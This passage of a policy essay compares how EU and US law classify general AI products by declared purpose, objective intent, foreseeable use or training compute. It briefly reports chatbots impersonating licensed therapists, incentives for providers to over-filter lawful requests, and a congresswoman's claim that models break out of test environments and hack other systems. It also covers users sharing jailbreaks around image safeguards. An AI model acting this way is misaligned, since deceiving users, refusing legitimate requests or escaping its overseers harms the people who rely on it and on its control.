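The 2021 rule deleted the sentence and added that the FDA will not regard a company as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers prescribe or use the product that way. In the FDA's example, a company sells a drug approved only for adults, and its sales data show that many practices treating only children are ordering it. If the company does not direct its sales staff to send those practices samples or information, the data alone do not show that it intends the drug for children.

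Knowledge of off-label use still counts when other evidence supports the same finding. Skadden's *FDA's Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) therefore concludes that the agency ended up where it had started, despite companies' repeated attempts to narrow the rules. King & Spalding trace the policy to a statement the FDA made in litigation in 2009. Shapiro had wanted the word "solely" removed so that such knowledge could never count, but he thinks the agency is unlikely to bring a case based on it unless there has also been significant unlawful promotion.

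General AI products would not qualify for this protection. It covers only products that already have a lawful medical use, as the FDA confirms in a footnote to the final rule. It also concerns use by health care providers, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are consumers. For products without any approved medical use, the 2020 proposal lists "known use" as relevant evidence in its own right and gives the example of people taking the chemical DNP to lose weight.

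If a chatbot developer's own data showed that millions of people upload test results, the FDA could therefore treat the developer's knowledge as evidence of intent, and the 2021 limit would not prevent it. The agency has not said that knowledge alone would be enough for such a product, but it cites a 1976 congressional report that allows the health secretary to consider how people use a product when deciding whether it is a device.

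The difference in treatment makes sense. When a doctor prescribes a drug off-label, the FDA has already reviewed the drug for some use, and a trained person judges whether the new use suits the patient. A consumer who relies on a general chatbot for a diagnosis has neither safeguard.

Some conduct falls between knowing about a use and promoting it. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market Demand for Off-Label Use* (2022) argues that companies should be free to respond to demand they did not create. A drug company could do this by making more pills. A chatbot's developer could add servers, which would be weak evidence of purpose. But if it trained the model to answer the medical questions that people keep asking, a reasonable person might conclude that the developer wanted people to ask them.

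### The free-speech objection

Much of the evidence for objective intent is what companies have said. Some commenters told the FDA that this made the rule constitutionally suspect, because the statements might be true and the First Amendment protects truthful commercial speech. They cited, among other cases, *United States v. Caronia* (2012). By the FDA's account, the 2nd Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that the government could not prosecute drug companies and their representatives for speech promoting the lawful off-label use of an approved drug.

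The FDA's answer relies on *Whitaker v. Thompson*, a 2004 decision of the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court. The court held that the agency may use a manufacturer's speech to infer intent to sell an unapproved drug. The decision followed a 1993 Supreme Court ruling that the First Amendment does not prevent prosecutors from using a person's words as evidence of motive or intent. The offence is selling an unapproved product, and the seller's words help to prove what the product was. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit gave the example of a copper bracelet, which the government may regulate if somebody markets it as a cure for arthritis.

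The two decisions conflict less than this suggests. The 2nd Circuit limited *Caronia* to approved drugs that doctors may lawfully use off-label, and in 2016 it noted that the decision had "left open" the use of promotional speech as evidence of intent. A New York district court read *Caronia* more broadly in 2015, but the FDA gives that ruling little weight because it was preliminary and courts elsewhere have ruled the other way. *Caronia* would be a weak defence for the developer of a chatbot that no regulator has authorised for any medical use, because the developer would not be promoting the off-label use of an approved product.

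Winning the free-speech argument might also help companies less than they expect. The FDA points out that a product's design and a company's knowledge are usually not speech. If courts stopped the agency from using advertisements as evidence, it would have more reason to examine how a product works and what the company knows about its customers.

Commenters also complained that companies cannot tell in advance what the FDA will treat as proof of a new use. The agency replied that the law uses intent as a standard in many areas, and that manufacturers have had little difficulty with these regulations since the first version in 1952. That claim is hard to reconcile with six years of argument over one sentence. The FDA does publish guidance on statements that it will not treat as proof of a new use, which helps makers of approved products. Developers of general AI systems, however, would have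 to reason from examples about stents and cough medicine.

### The European version

The AI Act defines intended purpose by the materials the provider supplies, and it has no open-ended list of evidence like the FDA's. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 move this definition closer to objective intent. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

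Paragraph 10 repeats the definition and notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside the intended purpose. Under paragraph 11, a provider should describe its system's function and envisaged uses, "leaving no ambiguity". If the system is meant for various contexts, the provider should describe them so that others can see whether any is high-risk.

Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases", and the system counts as high-risk. This applies in particular when the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

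Under the same paragraph, an exclusion in the terms of service does not work if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning allows for or promotes the excluded use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. Under paragraph 13, the provider still classifies its own system, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result.

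Suppose three companies sell the same general text model to businesses. The first advertises it for "any task in your office" and excludes nothing. The second forbids use in recruitment in its terms, but its website features a customer who uses the model to shortlist applicants. The third forbids use in recruitment in its terms, contracts, documentation and advertising, and features no such customer. Under paragraph 12, the first two systems are high-risk and the third is not, although all three can rank applicants equally well.

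Paragraph 12 of the draft also adds contracts, terms of service and usage policies to the documents covered by the Act's definition. A provider can use these documents to support an exclusion, but a contract with a recruitment agency could also defeat an exclusion.

Paragraphs 10 and 12 are in some tension, because one places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose and the other uses foreseeability to help decide what that purpose is. They are compatible if foreseeability matters only when the provider's materials leave a gap or contradict one another. A provider could still argue in court that the Commission has gone too far, because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and a company that never mentioned recruitment has not specified it. The Commission could reply that a company that advertises its product for any task has specified recruitment too.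 This seems the better reading of a slogan such as "any task in your office", but it is less convincing if the maker simply calls its product an assistant.

### Systems in several parts

A provider could also try to hide a product's purpose by splitting it across components. In a recruitment product, for example, one component might extract qualifications from CVs, a second might compare them with the job description and a third might sort the results. Each sounds like clerical help when described separately, but together they rank job applicants.

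The draft guidelines address this kind of product. Finn's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, an article from the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the guidelines explain how to assess complex or interconnected systems. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* also lists agentic systems, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, among the subjects the draft clarifies.

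Objective intent is a reason to judge the components together, because a company that connects them and sells the result has shown what they are for. This reasoning is harder to apply when three suppliers each sell one component and an employer connects them. The employer's conduct then shows the purpose, and the suppliers may not know about it. The Act's rule on changes of purpose could make the employer the provider, who would face the same documentation difficulties as the bank in the earlier example.

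### How companies and campaigners have responded

Companies' advisers are already treating the draft as a guide to enforcement. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls it the clearest indication so far of how the Commission and national authorities may approach classification. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the main reference available, although it is not binding. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, warns that a company departing from the guidelines will need to document its reasons. If companies follow this advice, paragraph 12 will influence what they write about their products well before the high-risk duties apply.

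Civil society groups have focused on enforcement in general. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that they had urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. Paragraph 12 would need that support, because an authority can find a contradiction between a provider's terms and its advertisements only if somebody compares them.

The draft's wording may still change. The Commission published it on 19 May, more than three months after the original deadline, and extended the consultation to 23 July. According to Secure Privacy, the Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

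### The developer who never slips

Suppose that, on its lawyers' advice, the developer of a general chatbot describes it as a writing and research assistant in every advertisement, contract, sales script and technical document, and excludes medical use and recruitment in each. No employee hints at any other use. People still use the chatbot for both excluded purposes because they can see for themselves that it works.

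Paragraph 12 would not apply to this developer because its materials are consistent. The excluded uses remain outside the intended purpose, however common they become. They count as foreseeable misuse, which a provider has to assess only if its system is already high-risk. The draft covers providers that contradict themselves through carelessness or deceit, but one that keeps its materials consistent can comply fully while its product screens thousands of applicants.

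American law also lets the regulator consider design and known use. But design is much weaker evidence of purpose for a general AI model than for a stent. A feature is evidence of an intended use to the extent that companies that intend the use are more likely to build the feature than companies that don't. In a purely illustrative example, an investigator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a company intends an undeclared use for its stent. The investigator then finds that the stent has an unusual size, which 90% of companies that intended the use would choose but only 2% of other companies would. That size is 45 times as likely if the company intends the use, so the probability of intent rises to about 92%.

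Now suppose the investigator finds that a general chatbot can interpret blood tests. Perhaps 95% of developers who intended medical use would produce a chatbot with this ability, but so would 90% of those who did not, because chatbots gain it from training on a wide range of text. The finding therefore raises the probability of intent only from 20% to about 21%.

More specific design choices would be better evidence of purpose. A maker of writing assistants would have little reason to build a tool for uploading laboratory results, or to train its model on thousands of doctors' answers to patients. A regulator would often need internal records to discover such choices. The FDA has used such records before, including companies' directions to their sales staff, but investigations take time, and people use the product in the meantime.

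Relying on a developer's knowledge could also discourage safety work. If records of how people use a chatbot can prove its purpose, a developer has a reason not to keep or study them, even though it needs them to find dangerous answers. Safety measures could also be used as evidence against a developer, because teaching a chatbot to recognise a medical emergency and tell the user to call an ambulance shows that the developer foresaw medical questions.

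If a company sends doctors extra warnings about an unapproved use of an approved drug to reduce the risk to patients, the FDA does not treat the warnings as evidence that the company intends that use. A similar exemption for AI developers would let them study harmful uses and guard against them without strengthening the case that they intended those uses. The exemption would have to exclude features that make a chatbot more useful for medical purposes, but these can be hard to separate from safeguards, since a chatbot that is better at recognising emergencies is also better at medical advice.

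Objective intent works best when a company must promote a use to profit from it. A supplement seller who cannot mention a disease may lose most of the customers who have it. A chatbot's users discover what it can do by trying it, so its developer can avoid mentioning a use and lose few of them. If customers find the use without advertising, the lost sales in the earlier calculation fall from €1 million to nearly zero, and the risk of reclassification at which the company breaks even rises from about 16% to about 21%. The actual risk also falls, because the company has run no advertisements for the use that a regulator could compare with its terms.

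## The case for following foreseeable use

If a developer calls its general chatbot a writing assistant in every document, medical advice falls outside the declared purpose, and a regulator has little evidence of objective intent to provide it. A test of foreseeable use would still hold the developer responsible for medical advice, because any reasonable developer would expect people to ask a general chatbot about their symptoms.

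Supporters point out that the harm a product does depends on how people use it. Wrong advice about a drug dose hurts a patient just as badly when it comes from a chatbot advertised for drafting emails. They argue that a law meant to prevent that injury should not classify products by their advertising.

Supporters also think the developer can predict use better than anyone else. It can test the model on thousands of prompts before release. If it hosts the product itself, it can study how people use it and change the model for everyone at once. A patient sees only her own conversations, and a regulator usually sees none. This argument is weaker for a developer that publishes a model for others to download, because it can no longer watch or control what happens to each copy.

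They also argue that a developer has an incentive to say little about what its product can do if it is judged by declared purpose, and can have an incentive to know little about its customers if it is judged by objective intent. Foreseeability removes most of the incentive to stay ignorant, because it holds a company that never studies its users to what a reasonable company would have learned about them.

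### Chatbots that act as therapists

Supporters have pressed the argument hardest in mental health. Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* described two articles from researchers in Dresden in December 2025. In one, published in npj Digital Medicine, Max Ostermann and colleagues argue that regulators should treat large language models with therapy-like functions as medical devices, with clear safety standards and continuous monitoring.

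The researchers accept that general models such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not designed as therapists. But a simple prompt can turn one into a humanlike character, and some chatbots give therapy-like guidance or impersonate licensed clinicians without regulatory approval. In an example from *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?*, a chatbot character on Character.AI claimed to be a licensed counsellor who had worked in therapy since 1999. A small disclaimer at the bottom told users to treat everything it said as fiction.

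European medical device law does not follow this reasoning. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) explains that a chatbot is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for specific medical purposes and for individual patients. The law's recitals exclude software intended for lifestyle and well-being. The maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, states that it is not a healthcare or medical device provider. The paper contrasts this statement with the way many customers use Replika.

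Regulators could regulate some of these products without a new test. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that the makers of therapy-like apps seem to choose their words carefully to avoid saying they provide therapy. Yet the maker of Ash told the FDA that its aim was general wellness and also calls Ash "the first AI designed for therapy". A regulator could use that slogan as evidence of objective intent. ChatGPT is a harder case. *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care* places it among the unregulated systems that nobody intends for clinical use but that people use to discuss their mental health.

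Classifying ChatGPT as a medical device because some users treat it as a therapist would be a drastic step, and it is unclear what an examiner would approve. A new version of the model could also change its behaviour in thousands of other uses. The Dresden researchers' practical recommendations are easier to apply. They want chatbots to state clearly that they are not approved mental health tools, avoid impersonating therapists, give only basic, non-medical information and direct people to professional help when needed. They also suggest simple open-access tools for continually testing chatbots against these criteria.

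A chatbot that met all these criteria would no longer be acting as a therapist, so there would be much less reason to call it a medical device. Together, the recommendations give a developer a choice between seeking approval for the therapy-like function and preventing the product from performing it. The disclaimer is one of several recommended precautions and does not settle the product's legal status.

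Under the second option, a developer would probably withdraw useful help rather than pay for clinical trials, as opponents of device rules warn.

### The ban on nudification systems

A European Union law now gives AI developers a similar choice. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a nude one.

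Governments disagreed about whether the ban should depend on purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects comments from member states, including two competing drafts. France wanted to ban systems "designed to" generate such material. Spain proposed to cover systems that create a false and harmful sexual depiction of a real person "with the objective, or the effect" of making it look genuine. Spain called its proposal a red line and said it was responding to the mass spread of such images from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

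Grok shows why the wording mattered. Because Grok is a general chatbot, xAI could have argued under the French draft that the company had not designed it to undress people in images. The Spanish draft would have covered Grok because of the chatbot's effects, but it made no allowance for safeguards. Under that draft, a company that had done everything possible to block such images might still have broken the law if one user got around the block.

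Finland opposed adding new prohibitions because they could delay the rest of the package. Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

The final text, in the European Union's July regulation, covers providers in two situations. In the first, generating the material is the system's intended purpose, as with an app sold for undressing people in photographs. If the text covered only this situation, the app's maker could avoid the rule by calling the same app a photo editor.

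The second situation closes that escape. A provider may not supply a system, whatever its declared purpose, if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

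Under the high-risk rules, a provider has to consider foreseeable misuse only if its system already counts as high-risk for some other reason. Under this ban, foreseeability helps decide whether a provider may sell a system at all.

### From classification to precaution

Suppose two companies sell photo editors built on the same image model. Both advertise them for improving holiday pictures, and both forbid sexual images in their terms. The first company's editor removes a person's clothes whenever a user asks. The second company has trained its editor to refuse, scans the output for nudity and investigates complaints. Only the first company breaks the law, even though neither intends the prohibited use and the model they share can produce sexual images.

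The ban therefore works as a duty to take precautions. A provider at risk of breaching the second part of the ban has to change its system, whereas it can escape the high-risk tier by narrowing what it says about the system. Under Recital 12 of the regulation, the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images.

The recital lists precautions that may count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on reports. It also lists "usage restrictions", so a clause in the terms of service has some value. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A clause that users can ignore is unlikely to meet that standard by itself.

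Fines give providers a reason to pay for precautions. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €400 million faces a fine of up to €35 million. If safeguards cost €2 million, they pay for themselves once they reduce the risk of the maximum fine by about 6 percentage points. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million, so the same safeguards need to reduce the risk by only about 1.4 points.

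The incentive is much weaker for the small companies that may run dedicated nudification apps. The Act applies the lower of the two ceilings to small firms, so one with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €70,000. Authorities will probably have to take these firms' apps off the market to stop them.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to generate the prohibited material. Treating deployers differently from providers makes sense because a deployer knows what it is trying to do, while a provider has to plan for many people whose motives it cannot see. People who create the material for purely personal reasons are not deployers, so the AI Act protects their victims only through the provider's precautions, although criminal law may also apply.

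According to Freshfields, the Commission already expected providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards before this ban, in its February 2025 guidelines applying the Act's original prohibitions to those systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that those guidelines do not cover the new bans. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on separate draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. Until final guidelines appear, providers must decide for themselves what "reasonable and adequate" means, although a fine could depend on it.

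### How reliable a safeguard has to be

No filter catches everything, and one that blocks 99% of prohibited requests would hardly slow down a determined user. If its failures are independent, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one image. If the filter missed only one prohibited request in 10,000, the same user's chance would fall to about 1%.

In practice, failures are not independent, because a trick that works once usually works again. AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a policy brief from a human rights organisation, points out that users share ways around safety measures in online forums, so a single discovery can make a rare failure common. This explains why the ban requires providers to correct misuse as well as prevent it. A company that fixes a known trick within hours may protect people better than one with a stronger filter that it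 never updates.

AlgorithmWatch wrote its brief in April, while legislators were still negotiating. It supported a ban only on systems without adequate safeguards, because nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail. It also argued that if a third party removes the safeguards from a model and builds a new application on it, that party should be liable instead of the original developer. The final text largely follows this approach.

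Foreseeable use is still difficult to apply to downloadable models. Under recital 12, providers must account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant technical modification, and their corrective measures must be reasonable given how they released the system, including as open source. A developer can fix a model it hosts for everyone, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. It is therefore fair to expect less correction from open-source developers. But the law then requires the least correction where misuse is hardest to stop, which is a reason to expect more of these developers before release. Much will depend on whether deleting a safety filter from a downloaded program is a "significant" modification, a term the regulation does not define.

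EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights groups including AlgorithmWatch, was more cautious about the final wording. The groups argued that developers should not be liable merely because someone can jailbreak, adapt or misuse a general-purpose system. They also complained that the amended high-risk rules rely too much on how providers describe their products. These positions are compatible because the groups want regulators to look past a developer's description and judge the developer by what it can reasonably control.

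They also warned that the ban could encourage companies to filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult expression and information about sexual health. The final text deals with jailbreaking better than with excessive filtering. A provider can be fined heavily under the ban for a filter that is too weak but not for one that is too strict, so it has good reason to block lawful images when in doubt.

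The drafters tried to limit the damage by defining the prohibited output narrowly. The ban on intimate material covers realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. It leaves out cartoons, nude images of people who do not exist and changes that add no nudity or explicitness, such as improving the contrast of an existing photograph. Testers can recognise most prohibited images, although no filter can detect from an image whether the person consented. Harmful therapy would be much harder to define, because a question that helps one patient may distress another.

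The United Kingdom appears to have chosen broader wording. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes an offence of making or supplying a tool that "can generate or facilitate the generation of" purported intimate images. If courts applied that summary literally, it would cover any capable image model, however strong its safeguards. The European test avoids this because it depends on foreseeability and counts safeguards in the maker's favour.

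### Product liability

Courts have long judged manufacturers by foreseeable use, though only after somebody is hurt. A company that makes kitchen chairs knows people will stand on them to change a light bulb, so it cannot assume they only have to be strong enough to sit on.

American product liability is mostly state law, but many courts draw on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe. The test for failure-to-warn claims is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of an alternative design.

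If a chatbot misreads blood tests, a user might bring a design claim, arguing that the developer could have made it refuse or send users to a doctor. A user might also bring a failure-to-warn claim, arguing that the developer knew about a common error and did not tell users. The words "not for diagnosis" would help the developer more against the failure-to-warn claim, because a warning does not prove that a safer design was unavailable. Developers have also argued in American courts that a chatbot is not a product at all, which would defeat both claims if a court agreed.

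Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when it decides whether the product is defective. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the recitals, reasonably foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The injured person does not have to prove negligence but must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

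That link may be hard to prove. If a chatbot wrongly tells a man that his blood test is normal and he sees a doctor six months later, his lawyer must prove that he would otherwise have gone sooner and that earlier treatment would have helped. The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination, so a job applicant whom a general chatbot unfairly ranked last could not get compensation under it.

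Liability can support a purpose gate but cannot replace one. It gives developers a reason to think about predictable uses before launch, without requiring a regulator to classify every product. But people can sue only after they are injured, and only if they find out what caused the injury and can afford a lawsuit.

### Would everything be foreseeable?

Critics of foreseeable use object that it has no natural limit. If each of *N* users has a probability *q* of using a product in a particular way during a year, the probability that at least one of them does so is

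1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

If a chatbot has 100 million users and only one user in ten million would attempt a particular misuse, the probability that somebody attempts it is about 99.995%. A developer of a popular product can therefore foresee almost any misuse that anyone can describe. If foreseeing a single case were enough to trigger the strictest duties, they would apply to every large general chatbot, as well as to spreadsheets and search engines.

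Small products pose a different problem because there are so many. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* cites a Forbes article on the launch of OpenAI's GPT Store, where users can publish their own versions of ChatGPT. Many of these chatbots were built for mental health, and about 3 million others were not but would take on that role if a user prompted them. Even if compliance cost only €1,000 per chatbot, an invented and very low figure, the total for those 3 million would be €3 billion. At €4 million each, the amount assumed in the earlier examples of a disclaimer's value, it would be €12 trillion.

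Nobody would pay that bill. Most of the creators would delete their chatbots, and a regulator with millions of registrations would struggle to find the dangerous ones. The calculation also overstates the cost, because it counts each chatbot separately even though they rely on the same few models. One safeguard in an underlying model can protect users of every chatbot built on it. This supports placing the duty on the company that can take the precaution most cheaply, which will often be the model's developer.

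A developer might also respond to a wider test by refusing every question about health. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles a million health conversations in a year. Its advice seriously harms 100 people and persuades 300 others to seek urgent care that they would otherwise have missed. Refusing to discuss health would prevent the 100 harms but lose the 300 benefits. Foreseeability alone can still push the developer towards refusal, the worse outcome, because injured users can sue, while people who never received the advice will not know what they missed.

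### Thresholds and credit for safeguards

Supporters can reply that "reasonably foreseeable" need not mean "conceivable", and that the law can add thresholds for likelihood and severity. The following invented figures describe one chatbot's users over a year:

| Use | Users | Chance of serious harm per user | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting blood tests | 500,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |
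| Identifying wild mushrooms to eat | 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 4 |
| Planning a wedding | 300,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.03 |

All three uses are foreseeable. A rule that applied only to uses expected to cause more than ten serious harms a year would cover blood tests but not the other two. If legislators also wanted to cover rare but very dangerous uses, they could add a second threshold of one serious harm per 1,000 users, which would cover the mushroom use. Neither threshold would cover wedding planning, although it is the second most popular use in the table.

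The same calculation gives the developer credit for safeguards. If the developer's precautions prevented 90% of the harm from blood tests, the expected number would fall from 50 to five, below the first threshold. Under objective intent, preparing for an expected use in this way can instead count against the developer.

These thresholds also have problems. A competitor with 50,000 users who upload blood tests would fall below the first trigger, with five expected serious harms, even though each of its users faces the same risk as the larger company's users. A limit based on risk per user would treat the two companies equally but would cover many tiny products. Legislators have to choose between concentrating on the largest harms and giving every user the same protection.

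Developers also lack reliable figures before launch, but they can learn from earlier products. By now, no developer of a general chatbot could plausibly be surprised that people ask it about their health. The test should not penalise a company for missing a truly novel use, because a reasonable developer would not have expected it. Once that use appears, the duty to correct observed misuse can apply, as it does in the ban on nudification.

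Hindsight makes a foreseeable-use standard harder to apply fairly. After a chatbot has harmed someone, the risk is likely to look more obvious to an investigator than it did beforehand. If developers had to write down before release which uses they expect and why they consider others unlikely, investigators would have better evidence than their own memory of what seemed possible. But a developer that records a risk and does little about it creates evidence against itself, so a rule that gives no credit for honest assessment would encourage companies to leave out the most worrying uses.

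Someone other than the developer must also check the safeguards. If developers alone decide whether their precautions are adequate, the law will still depend on their own declarations, now about safety instead of purpose. Claims about safety are at least easier for outsiders to test, since using a chatbot cannot prove what the company intended it for. A journalist can ask the chatbot to act as her therapist, record the answer and repeat the test after the company says it has fixed the problem.

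## The case for regulating by capability instead of purpose

Supporters of capability rules think regulators should not need to know what a model's developer intended, just as a journalist does not need to know it to test how a chatbot behaves. An examiner can work out what to check in a stent from its purpose, which is to hold open a passage in the body. A general model's purpose gives little such guidance because it rules out almost no uses. The developer trains the model first, and other companies then find uses for it, so a rule that applies only to products with a particular intended purpose depends on a decision the developer never had to make.

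Some dangers also arise before a model has any customers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that AI companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A model in testing has no label, advertisement or buyer to indicate its purpose. A capability rule can apply to it during training, or while only the company's staff use it.

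### The AI Act's separate track for models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by risk. The member states and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Act regulates by capability. Under Article 51, such a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps.

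Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or word fragments in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold of 10²⁵. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would put it just over the threshold.

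A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". For example, a provider whose training run went badly might show that its model performs far below the leading models. Calling the model a writing assistant should not help, because marketing is not a characteristic of the model. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the category.

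The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It considers benchmark results and the number of users, among other things. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

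These rules are further along than those for high-risk systems. Their duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Providers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but only following official standards would give them a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models.

### American triggers

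California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, the most advanced general models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European threshold. Both laws use revenue only to decide which developers count as "large" and so have heavier duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

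California's legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

Congress has three major frontier bills before it, none of them law. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version of one, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised. That version also starts at 10²⁶ operations, and adds two tiers based on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over three years:

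| Law or bill | Training operations | Further test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None, but the Commission can designate models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | A revenue test |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion; more duties above $5 billion and $10 billion |

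The July version would still require developers to publish each model's intended uses and restrictions, but this declaration would not determine whether the law applies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs co-sponsors, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also let the government limit how quickly a company's models become more capable. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have blocked new state duties on catastrophic risk.

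### The FDA's discussion paper

A regulator can also look at what a product does instead of how much computation went into training it. The FDA is exploring this approach for medical devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the discussion paper, on subjects such as risk, testing before sale and AI agents.

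The paper sorts risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential an error would be. Software that explains what cholesterol is would presumably rank low on both, while software that tells a diabetic patient to change an insulin dose would rank much higher. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make that output less directive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business federation, accepts this point about disclaimers in its letter *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asks for clearer criteria and worked examples.

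The FDA is also considering a "competency-based approach" to testing, partly inspired by how the medical profession examines and licenses doctors, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Medical schools do not examine students on every patient they might meet, and a similar approach could work for general products, whose stated purpose gives an examiner little to test.

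The Chamber would rather test specific tasks under "defined intended-use conditions". It has a point, because a doctor who passes a hard exam can usually handle easier cases, whereas an AI system may answer the exam questions and then fail on a simple case that is worded oddly. But testing only the intended tasks would let the maker choose what the FDA examines, which is also the weakness of relying on declared purpose.

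Whether these ideas apply to a product still depends on its intended use, because the paper is about medical devices. In 2024, the FDA's advisory committee limited the term "generative AI-enabled device" to products that already meet the statutory definition of a device, according to DataGuidance (2024). The FDA says the paper is not guidance and does not address whether the agency would need new legal powers.

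The Chamber wants the FDA to keep deciding whether each software function is a device, taking account of the functions Congress has excluded, before it considers the function's risk. It also says that using generative AI should not by itself make a tool a device. This is a sound reading of current law, because risk alone does not give the FDA authority over a product.

However, the result is hard to defend on safety grounds. The FDA could immediately apply its two measures of risk to a chatbot sold to diabetics as a treatment aid. Before applying them to a general assistant that gives the same wrong advice about insulin, it would have to show that the maker intended a medical use. MedTech Dive reported in September that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, even as consumer tools spread, so the FDA's scheme currently has almost no products to classify.

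The paper also raises the possibility that developers could file information about their underlying models with the FDA for device makers to rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a filing would not authorise a model for any medical use. Each device maker would still have to prove that its own product was safe and effective.

### A small model can be a dangerous therapist

Training compute is a poor predictor of harm in a particular setting. A hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, needs about 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the European threshold and a thousandth of the American one. If a start-up then trains it further on 50 million tokens of therapy transcripts and sells it as a companion for lonely people, the extra training creates most of the danger but adds only about 0.0025% to the total compute.

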